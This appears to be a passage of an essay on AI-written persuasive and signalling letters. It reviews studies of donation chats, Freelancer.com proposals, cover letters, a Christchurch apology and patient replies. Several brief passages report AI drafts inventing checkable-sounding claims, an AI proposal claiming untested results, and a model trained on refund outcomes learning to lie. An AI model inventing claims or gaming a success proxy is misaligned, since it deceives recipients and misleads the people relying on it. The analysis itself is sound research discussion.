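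This doesn't mean that the tenant should pack her letter with claims, because a landlord can stop reading a 1,900-word letter about a boiler. An unrestricted model wrote about that much over a typical conversation, but unlike a letter, it could respond to each doubt as it came up.

The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus people donated to Save the Children after a conversation about the charity. They talked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. Actual donations are better evidence than stated intentions to give, although the sums were small, the money was a bonus, and the canvassers had to type.

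A model can persuade well on average without understanding the particular person. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had people and OpenAI's o3 try to talk a partner into choosing one of three policy proposals. When the partner was a program that responded only to relevant facts, o3 did very well if it could see what the partner knew and valued. If it had to find this out by asking, it did no better than chance, while people did moderately well. With human partners, o3 was more persuasive than people were, but the advantage was significant only when o3 had this information about its partner.

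A model writing a single letter can't question the landlord. If the tenant knows that he ignores long emails or worries about his boiler warranty, she should put that in the prompt.

### When the letter works and still isn't good enough

An experiment that counts refunds will favour any false claim that helps win them, such as the tenant's invented letters. A model trained on refunds may then learn to lie, so a measured effect can also be an imperfect proxy for a letter's quality.

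Recipients may not provide much protection against inaccurate claims. Hackenburg and colleagues fact-checked the claims in their conversations and found that accurate and inaccurate ones were about equally associated with changes in opinion. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether people thought the persuader had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05).

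The researchers didn't assign true and false claims at random, so this doesn't prove that lying has no downside. People in the study were also hearing about national policy, which is hard to check during a 14-minute chat, whereas the landlord can check claims by searching his inbox. The danger is greatest for claims the recipient can't check, such as how cold the flat was on a particular night.

A letter can also mislead by leaving things out. Moore and colleagues designed their game so that the persuader wins by revealing some facts and withholding others. A high success rate therefore means that many partners chose a proposal they would have rejected with full information. A landlord could likewise agree to take 150 off the rent because the tenant's letter didn't mention that she turned away a plumber last week.

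A letter sometimes succeeds because of a difference that shouldn't matter. In experiments by Shin and colleagues, edited complaints got higher ratings although the facts were the same. If companies respond the same way, two customers with the same grievance are treated differently because one wrote more clearly. Shin and colleagues suggest that regulators could check for this. The benefit may also shrink as more people use AI, and their data only cover a period when, by their measure, fewer than one in ten complaints were AI-written.

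How long an effect lasts matters more for some letters than for others. Once the landlord has repaired the boiler, it makes no difference whether he still finds the letter convincing. But a charity that wants regular donors, or a tenant who wants lasting goodwill, needs the effect to last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving.

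Damage to a relationship is harder to detect than a rise in replies. Suppose the template that gets more replies also annoys some landlords, so the share of tenants who renew their leases falls from 80% to 78%. Detecting that fall would take about 6,500 letters per template by the same formula, because yes-or-no outcomes vary more when the rate is closer to 50%. A test with 3,800 letters per template would miss it about two times in five. The service would also have to wait until the leases ended, and by then it might have been sending the winning template for a year.

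## What recipients infer when a machine may have written the letter

Reply rates and refunds measure a letter's results, but not what the recipient concludes about the sender. Suppose the landlord infers from the friendly tone of the corrected Draft A that the tenant is patient and took trouble over the letter. If he then learns that a chatbot wrote it in ten seconds, the date of the fault and the request for 150 off are as believable as before. But he no longer has any reason to think she took trouble over it, and he may be less sure that she is patient.

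Someone deciding whether to call a plumber needs only the facts. But an employer reading a cover letter wants to know how able and interested the applicant is, and a judge reading an apology wants to know whether the defendant is sorry. These readers use the words mainly as evidence about the sender, so the same words can be worth more or less depending on who wrote them.

### How a costly signal works

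The economist Michael Spence set out the theory of such signals in 1973. Applied to cover letters, it goes like this:

1. An employer can't observe an applicant's ability before hiring.
2. A letter tailored to the job takes effort, and able applicants find it easier to write.
3. Passing for able is worth enough to repay an able applicant's effort, but not a weak applicant's.
4. Able applicants therefore send tailored letters more often, and employers learn to prefer them.
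5. If AI makes tailored letters almost free, weak applicants send them too, and employers lose their reason for the preference.

Let $g$ be the gain from passing for able, and let $c_H$ and $c_L$ be the cost of a tailored letter to an able and a weak applicant. The signal works as long as

$$c_H < g < c_L,$$

and it fails once AI pushes both costs below $g$.

Real signals are noisier than this. If a share $p$ of applicants are able, and a share $a$ of the able ones and $b$ of the others send tailored letters, then

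$$P(\text{able} \mid \text{tailored}) = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}.$$

Suppose 30% of applicants are able, and 80% of the able applicants send tailored letters, compared with 20% of the rest. A tailored letter then raises the chance that its writer is able from 30% to 63%. If AI raises the shares who send tailored letters to 90% and 85%, a tailored letter raises that chance only to 31%, so the employer learns almost nothing from it. The letters are no worse than before, and a panel of readers would still prefer a tailored one to a generic one.

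### Tailored proposals on Freelancer.com

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) tested this argument on Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a written proposal. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. For most applications, they could also measure the time between opening the job post and applying. Before ChatGPT's release, this averaged about a minute and a half, so even then the signal took little time to produce.

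To measure tailoring, they had Meta's Llama 4 Maverick model mark each proposal from 0 to 2 on nine criteria. Five covered tailoring, such as whether the writer had read the details and understood the goal. The other four covered general qualities, such as relevant experience and clear English. The final score, from 0 to 18, is

$$s = \frac{18}{28}\left(2\,\mathbb{1}\{d \ge 0.04\}\sum_{i=1}^{5} \text{custom}_i + \sum_{k=1}^{4}\text{generic}_k\right),$$

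where $d$ is the share of the proposal that would have to change to match the same worker's most similar other proposal. The term $\mathbb{1}\{d \ge 0.04\}$ is 1 if that share is at least 4% and 0 otherwise, so a pasted proposal gets no credit for tailoring. For example, a proposal with 8 of the 10 tailoring marks and 6 of the 8 general marks scores 14.1 if it is original but only 3.9 if the worker pasted it from an earlier application.

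On a small sample, the model's marks differed from a human reader's no more than two human readers' marks differed from each other.

| | Before ChatGPT | After 26 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.2 | 7.5 overall, 11.9 with the site's own AI tool |
| Price cut that would help an applicant as much as a typical rise in score (one standard deviation) | $26 | $15 |
| Scores of applicants who spent longer | Higher | Higher without the site's tool, lower with it |
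| Link between score and finishing the job with five stars | Clear | None detectable |

The pattern before ChatGPT fits the theory. The same worker got higher scores when she spent more time on a proposal, and workers who had spent more time were more likely to complete the job with a top rating. Employers paid for tailoring but placed no detectable value on the general criteria, so they don't seem to have rewarded good English for its own sake.

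Llama applied the same criteria throughout, but a high score stopped predicting good work once applicants could get one without effort. An LLM judge's scores can therefore stop being valid evidence about the writer even if they describe the text as accurately as ever.

Other changes may explain part of the decline. The average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63, so employers may have read each one less carefully. Galdin and Silbert tried to account for this by using clicks to estimate which applications an employer had considered, and they based the $26 and $15 figures on those applications alone.

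### What hiring might look like without the signal

Galdin and Silbert estimated how the loss of this signal affects hiring by modeling the market as it was before ChatGPT and then removing written proposals. In the simulation, workers in the top fifth for ability won jobs 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth won them 14% more often.

Without proposals, employers know less about ability and choose more on price. That hurts able workers, who tend to have higher costs and can't bid as low. Reputation is a poor substitute for proposals, because past ratings and the other information employers can see about a worker explain only about 3% of the estimated variation in ability. In the simulation, average wages fell by 5%, and employers were about as well off as before because the lower wages made up for weaker workers.

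Nobody observed these changes in hiring. The simulation treats written proposals as worthless, whereas employers in 2024 still gave them some weight. It also leaves out any other effect of AI, such as helping weaker programmers do better work. Galdin and Silbert estimated "ability" from workers' bids and the time they spent, using the signalling model's assumptions. The figures are best read as the size of the loss if the theory is right and the signal disappears completely.

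### When the site offered to write the letter

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same website around 19 April 2023, when it launched a button that writes a proposal from the job post. Only members on the more expensive plans had the button, and employers couldn't see who used it. Their data cover more than five million proposals for PHP programming and internet marketing jobs.

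Their measure of tailoring is the overlap in vocabulary between the proposal and the job post. A program turns each text into a list of word weights, with rare words counting for more than common ones, and calculates

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{v_p \cdot v_b}{\|v_p\|\,\|v_b\|},$$

where $v_p$ and $v_b$ are the lists for the post and the proposal. The result is 0 if they share no weighted words and 1 if the weights are in the same proportions.

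A proposal can score well by repeating the advert. In one example, an employer's advert asked for a scrolling section for a website and said it had to work on the demo site. The AI-written proposal claimed that its method "works on the demo site", with no sign that anyone had tried it. Like the tenant's invented letters, the claim was what the reader wanted to hear. The proposal scored 0.54, compared with an average of about 0.11 before the launch.

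Using the button raised the similarity score by about 0.18, more than one standard deviation, and access to it helped the weakest writers most. The link between tailoring and *callbacks* (when an employer contacts an applicant for a private chat) then weakened by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. The link between callbacks and a worker's past reviews became 22% stronger.

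The decline also affected people who hadn't used the button. The link with callbacks fell by 70% among AI-assisted proposals and by 36% among the others. Some of the others may have been written with ChatGPT, which the site couldn't detect. But employers couldn't tell the two groups apart with any certainty, so applicants who wrote their own proposals probably lost some credit too.

The 52% fall is large, but tailoring was a weak predictor of callbacks even before the launch. Once other features of the bid were taken into account, it explained 0.028% of the variation in callbacks before the launch and 0.010% afterwards.

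The abstract of the same study's first version, from September 2025, reported that access to the AI button helped individual applicants by raising their chance of a callback. Cui and colleagues estimated this effect by taking the change in callbacks among workers with access and subtracting the change among workers without it. The estimated gain was 0.43 percentage points, which was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

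In the revised version, the gain is 0.38 points, or about 5% of the earlier callback rate, and it passes that test. However, the method assumes that callbacks for the two groups would have moved in parallel without the button, and the result doesn't hold under plausible departures from that assumption. This is a real concern because workers with access had been sending about 19 bids per active week and the others about two. Cui and colleagues now describe the gain as suggestive but not robust.

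The monthly estimates are positive at first and mostly indistinguishable from zero later. They are too imprecise to show that the gain was temporary, though a temporary gain would make sense if employers needed time to become suspicious.

The share of jobs that ended in a hire or in completed work didn't noticeably change. That is compatible with Galdin and Silbert's simulation, in which the overall hiring rate fell by only 1.5% and the main change was in who got the work. Employers on this site could rely on reviews instead, but newcomers and school leavers applying for a first job don't have any.

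More than three-quarters of the AI-assisted proposals were sent within a minute of the click. An extra 3.2 minutes of editing was associated with a rise of 0.29 percentage points in the chance of an offer, from an average of 0.44%. But workers may spend more time on jobs that suit them, so the editing itself may not have caused the difference.

### Better letters, but no more interviews

*Labor Market Signals*, a study at Tilburg University, examined longer letters for permanent jobs. Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues asked 137 students at two Dutch universities to write a cover letter to one of four large companies, including Philips and PwC. Only some of the students, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT 3.5. Two recruiters from the company then marked each letter without knowing about the two groups.

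| Part of the letter | Gain with ChatGPT (standard deviations) | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.22 | No (significant at 10%) |
| Introduction | 0.25 | Yes |
| Closing | 0.28 | Yes |
| Layout and clarity | 0.16 | No |
| Motivation | 0.15 | No |
| Experience | 0.08 | No |

Students with ChatGPT were not significantly more likely to get an interview. Recruiters' interest depended most on clarity and motivation, and ChatGPT didn't significantly improve students' marks for either. Its effects on clarity seem to have cancelled out, because it cut language errors by more than a third but used longer words and made the text harder to read. Abbas Nejad and colleagues conclude that AI mainly improved the standard parts of the letter, which matter least.

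The evidence that ChatGPT didn't help with the motivation section is weaker than it sounds. The confidence interval runs from about −0.08 to 0.38, so a gain as large as the introduction's is quite possible. The model is also long out of date, and a current one may well write a more convincing account of why someone wants to work at Philips. If it does so for every applicant, though, recruiters will have a reason to stop believing such accounts.

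When the researchers had ChatGPT grade the letters, it gave higher scores to those it had helped write, though nobody told it which they were. A company that screens applications with a model could therefore reward AI-written letters even if its human recruiters don't.

The *Journal of Labor Economics* accepted the study in February 2026. The abstract of the final version, *Labor market signals* (2026), reports the same main findings about quality, interviews and recruiters' attitudes.

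### Whether readers can tell

Recipients can often only suspect that a machine wrote a letter. In a second experiment, Abbas Nejad and colleagues paid 401 recruiters to mark five letters each from a set of 12, half of them written with ChatGPT. One group knew that some letters involved ChatGPT and tried to identify them. They were right 49% of the time, no better than chance, and the more confident recruiters were no more accurate.

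Health professionals did somewhat better with replies to patients. Kaur and colleagues found that they recognised 73% of AI replies but only 50% of those that physicians had written. The first figure looks respectable until we ask what a verdict of "AI" is worth. If the professionals attributed the other half of the physicians' replies to AI, and a share $q$ of all replies come from AI, then a reply that they call AI really is AI with probability

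$$\frac{0.73\,q}{0.73\,q + 0.50\,(1-q)}.$$

If AI writes half of all replies, 59% of the replies that readers label as AI are in fact AI-written. If it writes one in five, only 27% are, so physicians wrote most of the replies labeled as AI.

Detection programs may do better on standard chatbot prose, but they can also fail. In the study of literary passages, the program caught nearly all the text from prompted models but almost none from the fine-tuned one. So a sender who tries to hide AI use may escape notice, while someone who naturally writes in a formal, tidy style comes under suspicion.

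The Tilburg recruiters' marks suggest that suspicion can affect how recruiters judge a letter. The table shows how much their overall marks for the best third of the letters differed, in standard deviations, from those of recruiters who knew nothing about ChatGPT.

| What the recruiters knew | Letters written without ChatGPT | Letters written with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Some letters involved ChatGPT, but not which | −0.16 | +0.04 |
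| Exactly which letters involved ChatGPT | +0.09 | +0.13 |

Recruiters didn't give a letter a lower mark when they knew it involved ChatGPT. The clearest difference, 0.25 ($p = 0.05$), is between the two figures for letters written without ChatGPT. Recruiters who knew that a good letter was the applicant's own work were also more likely to want an interview than recruiters who had to guess ($p = 0.01$).

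Abbas Nejad and colleagues interpret this as a reward for good human writing. Vague suspicion may instead have lowered the marks of good human letters, and full information may only have removed that suspicion. This would match the results on Freelancer.com, where proposals written without the site's button also lost value. The best third contained only two letters of each kind, so the result may depend on peculiarities of those four letters.

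### An apology in Christchurch

In February 2026, Judge Tom Gilbert sentenced a woman in Christchurch, New Zealand, who had burned down the house she was renting and later bitten a police officer. Landymore reports in *Woman Uses AI to Apologize for Burning Down House, Biting Cop* that the woman had sent one apology to the judge and another for the victims.

The judge suspected that AI had written both of the defendant's letters. ABA Journal's *Judge skeptical over remorse of defendant who used AI* quotes the court transcript, in which he says he asked two AI tools for a letter to a judge expressing remorse. The results convinced him that her letters were AI-written with small changes. Otago Daily Times' *Christchurch arsonist caught using AI to write apology letters* gives a different account of the check, in which he put her letters through ChatGPT to test them. When her lawyer asked, she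 admitted that she had used AI to "help".

His suspicion was right, but the comparison alone couldn't have established it. Apologies to judges follow conventions, and a chatbot learned those conventions from letters people wrote. To know how much the resemblance proved, he would also have needed to compare her letters with apologies defendants had written unaided.

The judge said that a computer-generated letter "does not really take me anywhere" as evidence of real remorse, though he added that he didn't think badly of her for using AI. Her lawyer had asked for a 10% reduction for remorse. The judge allowed 5%, which he thought might be generous.

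The judge started from 45 months and took off 15% for her guilty pleas, 20% for her background and mental health, and 5% for remorse, which left 27 months. The full 10% for remorse would have made it about 25. But that two-month difference doesn't measure the penalty for using AI, because he might have refused the full 10% anyway. She had offered to pay reparation, for example, but had saved nothing towards it.

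Apologies were weak evidence of remorse in court long before chatbots. A defendant who is sorry may be more willing to spend an evening on a letter, but the prospect of a shorter sentence gives every defendant a reason to do the same. Unrepentant defendants who write well could always produce a moving apology, and AI now lets everyone else produce one too. Paying reparation is better evidence because AI can't supply the money, although it also depends on what the defendant can afford.

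Other judges may weigh the same suspicion differently. One in Kelowna, Canada, suspected AI and still accepted the sentiment.

### People who can't find the words

The defence lawyer in Christchurch argued that the court shouldn't blame defendants for using AI, because some can't find the right words and look for help elsewhere. The Otago Daily Times reports that the judge partly agreed, calling AI a good tool because not everyone is equally good with words. The prosecutor also accepted that using AI didn't mean the defendant wasn't sorry, though she regretted losing the effort that goes into a letter.

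This argument exposes a weakness in letters as evidence. Suppose the quality of an apology is $r + s$, where $r$ is the writer's remorse and $s$ is skill with words, and the two are unrelated. The share of the variation in quality that comes from remorse is

$$\frac{V_r}{V_r + V_s},$$

where $V_r$ and $V_s$ are the variances of remorse and skill. If skill varies three times as much as remorse, the share is only a quarter, and a judge who trusts good letters is mostly rewarding education. A tool that evened out skill and left remorse alone would make apologies better evidence. A tool that supplies the remorse as well makes them useless.

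Some evidence supports treating these two kinds of help differently. Cui and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Wiles and colleagues with a program that mostly corrected job-seekers' spelling and grammar. The program improved their chances of getting work, and the employers who hired them were no less satisfied. We would expect this if poor spelling had been causing employers to overlook good workers. It also fits Galdin and Silbert's finding that employers valued tailoring and not general polish, since correcting someone's English doesn't do the tailoring for them.

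The recipient sees only the finished letter. A defendant who spent two hours telling a chatbot what she had done and whom she had hurt may hand in much the same page as one who typed a single sentence. She could attach her own rough notes, or the judge could ask her to explain the letter aloud. Notes and a spoken explanation are harder to get from a one-line prompt, though neither proves remorse.

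The tenant can similarly include details that the landlord can check. These are more useful than details that are only specific. Specific details used to suggest that a writer had taken care, but a model can invent them, as in the original Draft A. If she gives the date of her one email, the landlord can find the email in his inbox, and the detail will count in her favour whether she or a model wrote the sentence.

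### Telling patients that AI wrote the reply

A patient who writes to a doctor wants correct advice and may also want to know that the doctor read the message and cares. A Duke University survey of 1,455 people found that these wishes can conflict. Respondents preferred AI replies to human ones by an average of 0.30 points on the survey's rating scale, but were less satisfied with a reply when told that AI had written it.

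A hospital that looked only at satisfaction would therefore have a reason not to tell patients when it uses AI. But some of the satisfaction it gained by doing so would depend on the false belief that a clinician had chosen the kind words for this patient. Blind ratings are a good way to compare two texts because they hide who wrote them, but a patient might use that information to judge the sender.

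### Prejudice or reasonable inference

Authorship is relevant to some of the questions a reader may ask about a text, so people who mark one down on learning that AI wrote it aren't necessarily prejudiced. It is fair to call them prejudiced if they start to find the same sentences less clear, because the words haven't changed.

| Question about a reply or letter | Should learning of AI authorship change the answer? |
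|---|---|
| Is it clear? | No |
| Is the advice correct? | Perhaps, if the reader can't check it and doubts that anyone else did |
| Did the sender take trouble over it? | Usually yes |
| Does the sender care? | Somewhat, since a caring person may also use AI |
| Can this applicant write well? | Yes |

A single satisfaction rating combines these questions, so a lower rating can't show whether readers are being unfair. An experimenter could ask the questions separately. Everyone would read the same reply, with a randomly assigned label saying that a doctor wrote it, that AI drafted it and a doctor rewrote half, or that AI sent it automatically. If readers are inferring how much care and checking went into the reply, their ratings for those should rise with the doctor's stated role, while their ratings for clarity should stay the same. A penalty that was the same on every question, whatever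 the doctor's stated role, would look more like prejudice.

To be reasonable, recipients also have to adjust their judgment by about as much as the evidence supports. On Freelancer.com, tailoring had stopped predicting good work by 2024, so employers were justified in giving it much less weight. Patients have reason for some caution too, because the physicians in the simulation of faulty drafts missed most of the errors. But without figures for replies written without AI, patients can't know how much more cautious to be with AI-drafted ones.

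Even an inference that is accurate on average will be wrong about some people. A remorseful defendant who uses a chatbot because they write badly is doubted as much as an indifferent one who uses it to save effort, and a careful applicant with a formal style may be refused an interview because their letter reads like a chatbot's. Such mistakes matter more when the recipient has few other ways to learn about the writer. An employer can set a short test or hold an interview, but someone who gets a condolence letter can hardly ask the sender to write another.

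Requiring people to disclose AI use would tell recipients what they now have to guess, and 49% of the recruiters in the Tilburg study favoured it. But nobody can reliably catch those who don't comply. If readers penalise disclosure, the rule hurts honest senders, while dishonest ones still get credit for writing their own letters. Disclosure would be fairer if senders said what the AI did, since "it corrected my spelling" and "it wrote the whole apology" support very different conclusions.

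If a model writes warm letters for everyone, including a tenant who hates her landlord, recipients can no longer infer a sender's feelings from a letter's warmth, and people who do feel warmly lose a way of showing it. Developers won't discover this problem by comparing single letters, because each user may be better off with a warmer letter and every human or automated judge may prefer it.
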